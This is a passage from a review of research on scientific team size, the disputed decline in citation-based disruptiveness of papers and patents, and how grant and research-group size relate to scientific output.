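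Studies disagree about whether teams are becoming more hierarchical. Xu and colleagues report that the share of teams in which fewer than half the members lead rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. *Not Just Large* (2026), a preprint based on 150,817 papers with contribution statements, reports that teams are becoming flatter in every country studied. The contribution statements that Xu and colleagues collected begin in 2003, so their trend before then depends on a model's estimates of who led.

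### New collaborators

Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research*, measured a team's "freshness" as the share of members who had never published with any of the others. In 482,566 papers from the American Physical Society's journals, they found that D rose with freshness in teams of two, four and eight.

Entirely fresh teams, in which no members have worked together before, become rarer as teams grow, falling from 54% of two-author teams to 4.6% of eight-author teams. D rose with size among these teams, but fell with size among teams in which every member had worked with another member before. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest that large teams score lower partly because their members are more likely to have worked together before.

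This explanation depends on D. Self-citation could lower D for teams whose members have published together, whereas an entirely fresh team has no earlier joint papers to cite. Zeng and colleagues also report that fresh teams influence a wider range of subjects, but they measure this from citations too.

In a preprint that also uses D, Baten (2025) reports that teams with a larger share of beginners are more disruptive at every team size. Zeng and colleagues found the same for teams whose members had shorter careers. They suggest that younger researchers may be less attached to their field's usual beliefs.

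### Working at a distance

Team members are also increasingly in different cities. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, studied 20 million papers and 4 million patents and found that the average distance between co-authors had grown from about 100 km to nearly 1,000 km in half a century. They compared the share of papers and patents with a positive D.

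| | Team in one city | Remote team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, no controls | 28% | 22% | 6 points |
| Papers, with controls | 20.4% | 19.5% | 0.9 points |
| Patents, no controls | 67% | 55% | 12 points |
| Patents, with controls | 58.2% | 56.5% | 1.7 points |

The controls, which include field, period, team size and the identity of the authors, remove about 85% of the difference, so most of the apparent disadvantage of distance comes from who works remotely and on what.

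Counting papers with a positive D removes the influence of N_R, but longer reference lists can still lower the count, and the controls don't include list length. Lin, Frey and Wu still found a similar pattern without using D, by measuring whether a paper introduced a new scientific concept or a patent introduced a new technology code.

Their evidence on how people divide the work doesn't use D either. According to authors' contribution statements, the same scientist helped to conceive the research 63% of the time in a team based in one city and 51% of the time in a remote team. The chance that two authors conceived the research together was 34% in single-city teams and 28% in remote teams. In remote teams it was even lower when one author had far more citations than the other, but in single-city teams this gap made no difference. A junior scientist in a remote team is therefore more likely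 to do only technical work. This supports the view that new ideas depend on conversation, although scientists may also choose remote partners for projects that someone has already designed.

### Novelty without the disruption index

Researchers can also measure originality by whether a paper's reference list combines journals that rarely appear together, as Wu and colleagues did in the 2017 preprint. Lee and colleagues compare how often two journals i and j appear in the same reference list with how often they would by chance:

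commonness = (N_ij × N_t) / (N_i × N_j)

Here N_t is the number of journal pairs in all reference lists that year, N_ij is the number that combine journals i and j, and N_i and N_j are the numbers that include each journal. Suppose there are a million pairs, of which 10,000 include the first journal and 20,000 include the second. By chance, 200 pairs would combine the two. If only 20 do, the combination's commonness is 0.1, and a paper that cites both journals has made an unusual combination. A paper's novelty depends on its rarest pairs.

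By this type of measure, small teams have no general advantage. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) studied 17.9 million papers and found that the most influential ones mostly combined familiar work but added a few unusual combinations. It also found that teams were 37.7% more likely than solo authors to write papers with novel combinations in familiar areas. According to *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, a later chapter in *Knowledge and Networks*, the underlying shares of papers with unusual combinations were 36.1% for solo authors, 39.8% for two authors and 49.7% for three or more.

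Lee and colleagues matched this kind of measure to their survey of 1,493 projects, all with at least two authors. Novelty rose with team size up to about seven authors and then declined, while the chance of a paper reaching the top 1% by citations kept rising. When they added the variety of members' fields and how strictly each team divided up tasks to the model, the coefficient for team size fell from 0.27 to 0.02 and was no longer significant. Larger teams seem to produce more novel work mainly because their members know different things, so a funder could get much of the benefit by choosing members from different fields without enlarging the team.

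The evidence is weaker for the peak at seven than for the rise before it. The peak disappeared when Lee and colleagues counted everyone who worked on the project, including technicians and students who were not authors, or when they measured size by research funds. They found that funds still predicted novelty after controlling for the variety of fields and tasks. This gives some support to the equipment explanation, although research money also pays for people and time.

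Wu and colleagues' own novelty measure also rises up to about eight authors, while D falls over the same range. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which small teams are more original. The two measures capture different things, so if six specialists combine distant fields to solve a well-known problem, their paper will be novel by its references and developmental by its citations. Unusual references are also an imperfect sign of originality, because someone can have a new idea while citing only the standard journals in a field.

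### Experiments on groups

Psychologists can assign people to groups and watch them work, which researchers who study publications usually can't do. Xu and colleagues cite studies, some of them experiments, in which groups with more balanced communication did better at problem solving. In the research that Lee and colleagues review, larger groups underperform because their members find it harder to agree, spend more time coordinating, leave more of the work to others and have more emotional conflicts. Larger groups may therefore produce more ideas but be worse at choosing among them, and produce more in total but less per person.

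This makes the explanations about persuasion and coordination more plausible. But doing well on an assigned task is different from opening a new line of research, which may take years and often begins when someone chooses their own problem. The experiments are also a poor guide to how much an extra author changes a paper.

### Selection or cause

Scientists usually choose their own collaborators, often after they have chosen a problem. Xu and colleagues say that the causes of their patterns remain unclear. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that someone with an unusual idea may look for new collaborators to work on it, in which case the idea leads to the fresh team. The 2019 study compared papers by the same author, which accounts for lasting differences between people but not for differences between their projects.

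Lee and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by dropping projects that had gone largely as planned, since members can't have picked their team to suit a result they didn't expect. In the remaining projects, larger and more varied teams still produced more novel work, though the decline in novelty among the largest teams was no longer significant. Dropping the planned projects only partly solves the problem, because people who expect an exploratory project may still choose different collaborators.

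More statistical modelling doesn't necessarily explain why team size and disruptiveness are linked. A blog post, *Small teams disrupt? Maybe it was never about size* (2026), describes a preprint in which Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou argue that team size mostly stands in for how collaborators work together. They scored the drawbacks and benefits of adding people to a team in more than 14 million papers from 19 disciplines, then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. The estimate is reliable only if the model leaves out nothing that affects more than one of the three, and the type of problem could easily affect a team's size, its way of working and its disruptiveness.

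Researchers have begun to use changes in funders' rules as natural experiments to study how far a team's members connect separate research communities, but not to study team size. The National Academies' *Science Policy Research Report* on funding team science contains a hypothetical example of the right comparison for size. A programme officer has $1.5 million left and four proposals with the same top rating. One comes from a team of fifteen and three come from teams of five, and the large team proposes exactly the same science as the three small teams together. Wu, Lee, Zeng and their colleagues had no such matched proposals. They observed teams that had chosen their own members and usually their own problems.

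## Whether science is becoming less disruptive

Scientific teams have grown for decades, so if larger teams write less disruptive papers, the average paper should have become less disruptive. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (*Nature*, 2023), Park, Leahey and Funk reported that it had, by a wide margin. They scored about 25 million papers published from 1945 to 2010 in the Web of Science and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010, and repeated the main analysis on 20 million papers from four other databases. More than 300 news outlets covered the study, according to INSEAD, the business school where Michael Park now teaches, and it came up in Congressional hearings and White House speeches.

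### How far the scores fell

CD5 fell in every broad field. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls. Park and colleagues calculated these percentages from unrounded scores.

| Field | Average CD5, first year | Average CD5, 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science papers | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Physical science papers | 0.36 (1945) | 0 | 100% |
| Computing and communications patents | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
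| Drug and medical patents | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Across all papers, the average disruptiveness score fell by 0.27 between 1945 and 2010, and 0.22 of that drop came before 1972. Park and colleagues found the same downward trend in papers from *Nature*, *Science* and PNAS and in Nobel-winning work, so a growing number of weak papers can't be the whole explanation. They also doubted that scientists had used up the easy discoveries, because different fields would probably have run out at different times. The decline was similar across fields, which supports that argument, but a fault shared by all the records would also make the fields look similar.

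The number of highly disruptive papers published each year, those with a CD5 above 0.25, stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers rose sharply. If 1,000 of 50,000 papers were highly disruptive in one year and 1,000 of 500,000 in a later one, the share would fall from 2% to 0.2%, even though scientists had opened just as many new directions. The 2023 result therefore concerns how much disruption each additional paper brings, not the total amount.

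Park and colleagues attributed part of the decline in disruptiveness to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. Scientists increasingly cited the same popular papers, their own papers and older papers, and all three habits were associated with lower disruptiveness scores. Their recommendations included longer awards that support individual careers instead of single projects.

### Changes in wording

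In their 2023 study, Park and colleagues examined the words in titles as well as citations. They reasoned that disruptive work should introduce new words, so they divided the number of different words in each field's titles each year by the total number of words. Between 1945 and 2010 this ratio fell by 76.5% in the social sciences and 88% in technology, with other fields in between. The share of word pairs that were new to a field also fell. The most common verbs in titles changed from verbs such as "produce" and "make" to "improve" and "use".

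The first two measures are weaker than they look, because both tend to fall as a field publishes more. Writers reuse common words, so ten titles might contain 80 words, 60 of them different, while a thousand titles contain 8,000 words, only 2,000 of them different. The ratio of different words to total words drops from 0.75 to 0.25, even if the titles are just as original. New word pairs also become harder to find as a field uses more of them. Park and colleagues got similar results from normalised entropy, which measures how evenly writers use their vocabulary, but this measure doesn't fully remove the problem. The change in verbs doesn't depend on volume in the same way and is suggestive, though Park and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to classify words as disruptive without their context.

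### Records with no references

The main challenge to the reported decline is a preprint by Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. They traced most of the decline to zero-reference records, database entries that list no references and therefore score exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites them.

The 2023 analysis included many such records, but its histograms of CD5 did not show them. Park and colleagues drew the histograms with a version of the seaborn plotting library that dropped the largest values without warning. This hid 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored exactly 1. They were missing only from the histograms and were still included in the averages.

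The hidden papers, which all scored 1, made up 4.3% of the 22.5 million papers with a score. The average CD5 overall was 0.040, so the remaining papers must average slightly below zero. A change in the share of papers scoring 1 can therefore move the average a long way. Suppose 250 of every 1,000 cited papers in an early year are zero-reference records, which score 1, and the others average zero. The year's average is 0.25. If better record-keeping cuts the number of zero-reference records to 10 in a later year, the average falls to 0.01, although no paper has become less disruptive.

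When Holst and colleagues dropped every work that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. This may have removed some papers that had references, because the public version of the Web of Science data didn't show which papers lacked them. Holst and colleagues could check this in SciSciNet, the open database that Huang and Xie also used, where 97% of the 8.9 million papers that scored 1 had no recorded references. Among patents that scored 1, 78% had none.

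They also checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had no recorded references and a disruption score of 1. Of these, 93 papers and 98 patents did contain references. Nearly all of the scores were therefore database errors, which became less common over time, so a falling average score could reflect improving records.

The 2023 study controlled for the number of references and still found a decline. But its regression assumed that each additional reference changes CD5 by the same amount, so it couldn't capture the sudden drop from 1 for papers with no references to around zero for papers with a few. Holst and colleagues added an indicator for records with zero references. In SciSciNet, this raised the share of variation in CD5 that the regression explained from 15% to 95%. Almost all the variation in that database is between papers that have recorded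 references and papers that don't.

### How much of the decline survives

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in a 2025 preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They ran their critics' regression, including the new indicator, on the data from their 2023 study. Predicted CD5 still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They also pointed out that Holst and colleagues had found significant falls in their own regressions but had not discussed them.

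The table compares the estimated falls before and after adding the indicator. All the regressions also control for field, number of references, and the average number of authors and references in each field and year.

| Data | Fall by 2010 without the indicator | Fall by 2010 with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, Web of Science (Park and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.082 | 80% |
| Papers, SciSciNet (Holst and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.04 | about 75% |
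| Patents (Park and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.155 | 58% |
| Patents (Holst and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 57% |

The two sides agree on the numbers much more than on how to describe them. Records that list no references account for most of the decline that the 2023 study measured, but a smaller decline remains without them. This smaller decline is statistically significant, but nearly any difference would be significant in a sample of 22 million papers.

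It is harder to say whether 0.082 is large. Park and colleagues equate it with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131), or with moving a paper from the median to the 93rd percentile. Neither comparison is very informative. The gap between average and Nobel papers is a poor benchmark because Wei and colleagues found Nobel papers no more disruptive than others from the same journal issues, and percentile ranks magnify small differences between scores near zero.

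Park and colleagues have a stronger case on data quality. The share of works with no references was nearly three times as high in the critics' data as in the 2023 study's data. SciSciNet includes editorials, news items and book reviews, which often cite nothing, and humanities papers, whose footnotes databases record badly. Close to 70% of the humanities works had no recorded references. Park and colleagues had excluded both groups in 2023. They also looked up the 100 sampled papers in the Web of Science. It contained 48 of them, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded. The 2023 study's data had excluded the other three because two were not in English and one was not a research article.

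The finding that 93 of 100 papers had references therefore applies only to SciSciNet, and doesn't show how many of the 972,161 hidden papers in the Web of Science were errors. Some may really have had no references. Park and colleagues think such works belong in the analysis because pioneering work may have little to cite, and they name several founding patents of biotechnology that cite no earlier patents. But every such work scores 1 once it is cited, whether it founded an industry or reported a minor result, so including these works doesn't help identify which of them were disruptive.

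Park and colleagues also measured the trend without any zero-reference papers, using scores that SciSciNet's creators had already calculated. The average paper's score still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Other versions of the index fell too, including D without N_R, which dropped by 16 points in the Web of Science and nearly 10 in SciSciNet. These results make it unlikely that zero-reference records explain the whole decline. Longer reference lists could still be a cause, because they lower all these measures.

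### Randomly rewired networks

Both sides also tested whether chance could produce the decline. In the 2023 study, Park and colleagues shuffled citation links much as Huang and Xie later did, leaving each paper's numbers of references and citations unchanged, but swapped links only where the publication years matched. They made ten of these rewired copies of the network and compared each paper's real score with its scores in the copies:

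z = (CD5 − average rewired CD5) / standard deviation of rewired CD5

The average z fell over time, and Park and colleagues concluded that papers were increasingly less disruptive than chance would predict.

Holst and colleagues plotted the average scores instead of the z-scores and found that they declined almost identically in the rewired networks and the real one. A paper with no references still has none after rewiring, so it scores 1 in every copy. They also found that the gap between real and rewired scores was narrowing, and suggested that z fell because its denominator, the standard deviation, shrank. For example, a gap of −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a z of −1. If the gap halves to −0.01 and the standard deviation falls to 0.005, z becomes −2, although the real score is now closer to chance.

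Park and colleagues replied that the similarity is unsurprising, because rewiring leaves N_R almost unchanged and N_R strongly influences D. When they compared the networks again using D without N_R, the real average fell and the rewired average stayed flat. They also added each paper's rewired score to the critics' regression and still found significant declines for papers and patents.

The flat line is weak evidence because rewiring reduces N_B almost to zero, as it did in Huang and Xie's test. D without N_R is therefore close to 1 in every rewired network, however long the reference lists are. It can't show how much of the real fall comes from longer lists turning N_F papers into N_B papers. Park and colleagues are right that rewiring can't single out zero-reference records as the cause, since it also preserves the length of every other list. But this supports Petersen and colleagues more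 than it supports the 2023 study. If random citations between papers with the same numbers of references and citations reproduce most of the fall in D, the fall is weak evidence of a decline in originality.

### The exchange in *Nature*

*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the critique was submitted. The earlier preprints already included the regression results, the check of original documents and the competing analyses of rewired networks. The final critique has a more cautious title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption".

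The universities' statements about the exchange are less cautious. Holst's university, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), said that correcting the errors removes "almost the entire decline". Vincent Ginis, who led the research there, added that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD described the surviving decline as large. It also claimed that one in five works in the critics' sample is not research, including millions of editorials, obituaries and children's books that by their nature cite nothing. That claim is hard to reconcile with the critics' finding that only 7 of 100 sampled papers lacked references, although they sampled only records that someone had cited.

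The two sides also disagree about the data. Holst told The Economist that his group had reconstructed how the original study used the Web of Science and that the critique held there too. Russell Funk replied in an email that Holst's group had done the reconstruction improperly.

### Patents

The patent results have a more specific problem. Park and colleagues used digital records that begin in 1976 and ignored citations to anything older. The recorded references of a patent from 1980 could therefore span at most about four years, while those of a patent from 2010 could span more than thirty.

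*Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2026) restored citations missing from the 2023 data for 3.7 million patents and recalculated CD5. For example, one patent issued in 1980 cites 13 earlier patents, published between 1958 and 1974, but has no references in the 2023 data.

| | 1980 | 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring citations to patents before 1976 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
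| Including them | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The missing citations therefore explain 0.30 of the 0.34 fall, or 88%. To confirm that the cutoff was responsible, Macher and colleagues ignored citations to patents from before 1986, and then from before 1996. Each time, the average score started high and fell sharply just after the new cutoff. This is convincing because the timing of a real decline in invention would not depend on which cutoff the researcher chose.

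Their result also casts doubt on the fall of 0.155 that Park and colleagues reported for patents. The indicator in that regression marks only patents with no recorded references, so a patent that cites ten others but has only two recorded still gets an inflated score. Such patents are most common in the early years, so missing citations probably account for some of the fall.

Macher and colleagues found a second gap, which affects recent patents. Since late 2000 the American patent office has published applications before deciding on them, and inventors now often cite the application instead of the granted patent. Ignoring those citations makes recent patents look more disruptive than they are. With both corrections, average CD5 fell slightly until 2005 and then stayed about level to 2016. The number of highly disruptive patents rose, especially after 2008. Macher and colleagues did not question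 the index, so doubts about whether D measures disruption apply to these results too.

### An inventory of 105 studies

Funk told INSEAD that the finding holds every time his group tests it, and INSEAD added that more than 100 independent studies have documented the decline. That figure appears to come from *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, a February 2026 preprint by a group that includes Park, Leahey and Funk and is led by Xiangting Wu (not Lingfei Wu of the 2019 study). The group collected 1,587 works that cite at least one of four well-known papers on disruption and kept the 105 that reported original evidence on a trend. Most of the 105 found a decline.

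The studies are not independent enough for their number to be persuasive. Park, Leahey or Funk wrote at least five of them, including the 2023 study and the reply to its critics. Many use D or a close variant. Twenty use Microsoft Academic Graph, and another seven use SciSciNet, which is derived from it. If zero-reference records or longer reference lists distort the index in one of these studies, they may distort it in others. The selection method also favours work that uses the index, because all four of the method's starting papers helped to develop or popularise it.

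The inventory also counts studies that find any decline, however small. It lists the critics' preprint as evidence of decline because the preprint's regressions contain significant negative trends. It includes an earlier version of Macher and colleagues' paper too, with a note that the decline found there was more modest. Both entries are accurate, but counting studies that find some decline can't settle a dispute about how large the decline is.

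Wu and colleagues argue that exceptions to the decline in disruption are evidence against a fault in the measurement, which should lower scores everywhere. Disruption rose, for example, in fetal surgery and in economics papers that use machine learning. But a fault can affect some fields more than others. Macher and colleagues found that missing citations inflated early scores much more for mechanical patents than for information technology patents, where inventors cite newer work.

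### Evidence that uses no citations

The entries in the inventory that don't use citations are the most useful, because missing references and long reference lists can't affect them. They do not confirm the 2023 result, mostly because they measure something else.

Research on patent texts comes closest to matching the decline in disruptiveness. Bowen and colleagues found that the average disruptive potential of American patents had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Boot and Vladimirov also found a growing share of non-disruptive patents using several measures, some based on text. Other text measures show different trends. Yang's rose and fell with the economy while CD5 declined steadily, and Macher and colleagues cite a study by Braguinsky and colleagues that found a sharp increase in novel patent applications after 2005.

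Economists have studied whether new firms displace old ones. Bessen reported that a leading American firm is now less than half as likely to lose its position to a rival as it was in the late 1990s. That likelihood stopped rising and began to fall only around 2000, when the average CD5 of papers had already been falling for half a century. Market dominance can also grow for reasons unrelated to research, such as mergers or slower population growth.

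Other studies applied the logic of the index to similarities between products or works of art. They found declining disruption among 4,114 car models, 12,554 mobile phones, recordings of Brazilian forró music and 11,000 Japanese woodblock prints. The earliest items in each collection have few recorded predecessors, so they may score as disruptive for the same reason that patents from 1980 did. Among the prints, disruption was stable within individual schools of artists. These declines are not evidence that scientific papers have become less disruptive.

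### Research productivity

Bloom and colleagues (2020), economists who study growth, provide evidence of a different kind. They compared the growth that research produces with the amount of research that went into it, and concluded that productivity per unit of research in the United States halves about every 13 years, as Macher and colleagues quote. The relation is simple:

growth = research productivity × research effort

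If research productivity halves every 13 years, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Over 65 years, the period covered by the 2023 study's data on papers, effort would have to increase 32-fold.

The finding that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rely on citations, so none of the objections to D apply. It also agrees with the steady number of highly disruptive works in the 2023 study, since a constant number of such works from a growing number of researchers means fewer per researcher. But research can take more effort without becoming less disruptive. Scientists might open new directions as often as before but get less growth from each one, or they might need more people to solve the same kinds of problems. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore stronger than the evidence that papers are becoming less disruptive.

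### How much larger teams explain

A shift towards larger teams can lower the average D even if the average for each team size does not change. The numbers in this table are hypothetical.

| Authors | Average D, both periods | Share of papers, early | Share of papers, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 60% | 15% |
| 2 or 3 | 0.03 | 30% | 35% |
| 4 or more | 0.01 | 10% | 50% |

The early average is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.046. The late average, calculated in the same way, is about 0.025. Disruption appears to have fallen by nearly half, but only the mix of papers has changed. To separate the two effects in real data, one can split the change in the average into two sums:

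change in average D = Σ (change in share × early D) + Σ (late share × change in D)

Each sum runs over the team sizes. The first sum is the part of the change due to team growth, which in the example is all of it.

This calculation assumes that team size itself causes the differences in D. If large teams score lower only because of their reference lists or the problems they take on, the first sum still describes the data correctly, but making teams smaller would not reverse the decline.

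Neither the 2023 study nor the inventory's synthesis estimates how much of the decline is due to team growth. A rough estimate can be made from the 2017 preprint by Lingfei Wu's group, in which each additional author was associated with a drop in D of 0.00027. The average paper had 2 authors in 1954 and 5.5 in 2014, so team growth would lower average D by about 0.001, or around 1% of the 0.082 fall that remained in the critics' regression. The estimate is crude because it assumes the same drop for every added author and combines scores with different citation windows.

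Team growth could explain more of the decline when disruption is measured in percentiles. Disruption fell by 70 percentile points between one author and fifty in the 2019 study, while the average paper's disruption fell by only 15.5 points over 65 years. Moving from two authors to five or six might therefore explain several of those 15.5 points. Park and colleagues compared the 15.5-point fall with a rise in team size of 28 percentile points to show how big the fall was, and did not claim that one trend caused the other.

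The regressions provide little evidence that team growth explains much of the decline in disruptiveness. When Park and colleagues (2023) added average authors per paper and several other controls, the estimated decline for papers became larger. They added the controls together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. In Holst and colleagues' version, CD5 was slightly higher in fields and years with larger teams, by about 0.004 per additional author. That result doesn't rule out an effect of team growth, because it concerns averages for whole fields, and the regression's year effects absorb any growth that all fields shared.

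The inventory does include an estimate for a different cause, firms deliberately preventing disruptive innovation. In a working paper on patents from 1990 to 2010, Bräuer built an economic model of this behaviour and attributed 52% of the decline to it. The estimate depends on the model being right about how firms behave, and on there having been a decline of that size to explain.

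## Grant size, group size and the returns to research money

Funders pay for grants rather than for a number of authors, and grants pay for research groups. Funders therefore most need to know how much more research they get from a bigger grant or a bigger group. The studies that address this mostly count papers and citations, which avoids the disputes about D but doesn't separate disruptive work from developmental work.

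Many of them fit a power function:

output = a × budget^b

Here a is a constant, and the exponent b describes the returns to scale. If b is 1, doubling the budget doubles the output (constant returns). If b is 0.7, doubling the budget raises output by only 62%, so each extra dollar adds less output than the one before (diminishing returns). If b is above 1, large grants produce more output per dollar than small ones.

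If b were 0.7, a group with a tenth of a funder's budget would produce 0.1^0.7, or about 0.20, times as much as a group with all of it. Ten such groups would therefore produce twice as much as the single group for the same money. In general, n groups sharing a budget equally produce n^(1 − b) times as much as one group with the whole budget.

| Exponent b | Output of ten groups, relative to one |
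|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 |

The case for many small grants therefore depends on how far b is below 1.

### Grant size in Canada

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, estimated b for 374 university researchers who received grants in 2002 from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They compared each researcher's grants over four years with the number of papers published, the citations to those papers, the citations to the most cited one, and the number of papers in roughly the top 5% of the discipline by citations.

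| Outcome | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the most cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Eleven of the twelve exponents are below 1, and Fortin and Currie concluded that "many small" grants beat "few big" ones. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because only seven of the exponents differ significantly from 1, and none of the three for total citations does. Fortin and Currie also found that output hardly changed with funding among the smallest grants. When they left those out, the exponent for papers was 0.98 in animal biology and 1.12 in chemistry. They say that their conclusion survives this exclusion, but both exponents are close to constant returns and favour neither strategy.

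They also compared one researcher on a large grant with two researchers on half as much each. The pair's best paper received about 14% more citations than the single researcher's best paper, partly because a pair has two chances of a hit. The pair also wrote 20% more highly cited papers.

Grant size explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers in any outcome. Researchers whose grants grew over the next four years did not, on average, publish more. Those who had published a lot in the first period tended to do so in the second, so some of the relation between money and output may exist because productive people win larger grants. The grants were small by American standards and paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, since Canada pays for major equipment through a separate foundation.

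### Group size in British biology

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, measured group size instead of funding. They emailed 2,849 British biologists who led groups and used the replies of 398 who had been at the same institution for five years. The average group had 7.3 members, including its leader, and published 22 papers in those five years.

Papers rose with group size to the power 0.57, so doubling a group raised its output by about 48%. Coordination costs are the obvious explanation, but Cook and colleagues found no sign of them. A straight line fitted the data as well as a curve did:

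papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

Each additional member was associated with about the same number of extra papers in small and large groups alike. Output per person falls as a group grows because the leader accounts for about ten papers, and a larger group spreads these over more people. A leader with nine members would produce about 27 papers, while two leaders with four members each would produce about 35. The gain of eight papers comes entirely from replacing a member with a second leader.

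Leaders cost more than students and postdoctoral researchers, so the comparison depends on salaries. On these figures, a leader contributes as much as about 5.3 members. Cook and colleagues calculate that small groups lose their advantage if a member costs less than 20% as much as a leader, a ratio they think unlikely in Britain. They also expect that recruiting more leaders would lower the average quality of leaders.

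The estimate for leaders may be too high. Cook and colleagues counted each group's members on the day the leader replied, but counted papers over the previous five years. Some groups had presumably grown or shrunk in that time. Such errors flatten the fitted line, which lowers the estimated productivity of each member and raises the leader's.

Cook and colleagues also report diminishing returns in quality, because average citations per paper rose with group size to the power of only 0.12. This is a misreading, since there is no reason to expect an average to double when a group doubles. An exponent of zero would mean that large and small groups write equally well-cited papers, so 0.12 is a slight advantage for large groups. Adding 0.12 to the exponent of 0.57 for the number of papers gives roughly 0.7 for total citations, the value in the hypothetical calculation.

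### The best-funded researchers in Québec

In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) studied the grants from 1998 to 2012 and the papers from 2000 to 2013 of all 12,720 researchers in Québec's universities. About a fifth of the researchers in health and the social sciences held 80% of the money. The table shows the exponents for the number of papers and for the number of papers among the 10% most cited in their specialty, before and after Mongeon and colleagues removed outliers.

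| Field | Papers, everyone | Papers, no outliers | Top 10% papers, everyone | Top 10% papers, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

In natural sciences and engineering, leaving out 60 of 3,142 researchers changed steeply diminishing returns into roughly constant returns for papers and increasing returns for highly cited papers. If output rises with funding to the power of 0.32, ten groups sharing a sum of money would produce almost five times as much as one group with the whole sum, but only 1.2 times as much if the exponent is 0.92. Because the result depends so heavily on 2% of the sample, it is a poor basis for setting the size of a grant.

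The outliers also matter for policy because they include the best-funded researchers. In natural sciences and engineering, the 20 best-funded researchers received 40 times as much funding as the rest and published five times as many papers, but their citation rate was slightly below average. In health, the top 20 received 27 times as much funding, published six times as many papers, and were cited 1.68 times as often as the average researcher.

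Mongeon and colleagues found that most of these people were older researchers with administrative duties, including many deans and heads of department. The study divided each joint grant equally among the applicants. If a dean is listed on an application but three colleagues do the work, the study credits the dean with a quarter of the money and little of the output. The figures may therefore reflect how universities apply for money more than what a large budget does for a working scientist. Mongeon and colleagues recommend smaller grants for more researchers, but say that they can't infer a causal mechanism from their data.

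### The wider literature

The largest review of the subject is by Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*. They screened 3,567 articles and read 92 closely, 24 of which had data on funding and performance. Nineteen of those compared grant size with results, and 17 found that larger grants brought no benefit, worse results, or diminishing returns above some threshold. The other two found that performance rose with funding but did not test whether the rise slowed.

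The 17 entries in the tally are less uniform than they look. They include both Canadian studies described above and two blog posts by Jeremy Berg about the same set of American grants. They also include a study of 623 American heart and lung grants, in which a group of grants with a median of $1.87 million had about the same citation impact per million dollars as a group with a median of $1.03 million. These constant returns give a funder no reason to prefer either size.

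The funding level at which returns diminish also varies widely. Berg found only modest gains for laboratories with more than about $250,000 to $300,000 and a decline above $750,000, although Cook and colleagues point out that he offered no statistical evidence for the decline. In a study of 1,755 mental health grants, returns to basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million. More than half of the 92 papers concern the United States or Canada, and nearly half cover medicine.

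Aagaard and colleagues conclude that most countries have probably concentrated funding too much, but that grants can also be too small. They suspect that citation measures understate the benefits of spreading funding more widely, because they can be biased against novel work.

Funding can also become concentrated without anyone choosing it. In their 2020 preprint *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, Madsen and Aagaard found that a small elite of researchers and a few topics received a large share of Danish funding. They suggest that public and private funders use similar criteria and don't coordinate. A funder that gives modest grants may therefore still be adding to a researcher's large total.

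### When splitting the budget stops paying

The calculation with ten groups assumes that every dollar goes into research. Real groups have costs that don't depend on their size, such as a leader's salary, administration and a minimum of laboratory space. Suppose each group must first spend a fixed share c of the funder's total budget on these costs, and its output depends on what is left, with b still at 0.7.

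| Fixed cost per group, share of total budget | One group | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 0.96 | 1.23 |
| 8% | 0.94 | 0.65 |

At 5%, ten groups spend half the budget on fixed costs and keep only a small lead. At 8% they produce less than one group would. The best number of groups in this model has a simple formula:

n = (1 − b) / c

With b at 0.7, the best number is six if the fixed cost is 5% and 30 if it is 1%. Fixed costs differ between fields, which may be one reason the thresholds in the review differ so much.

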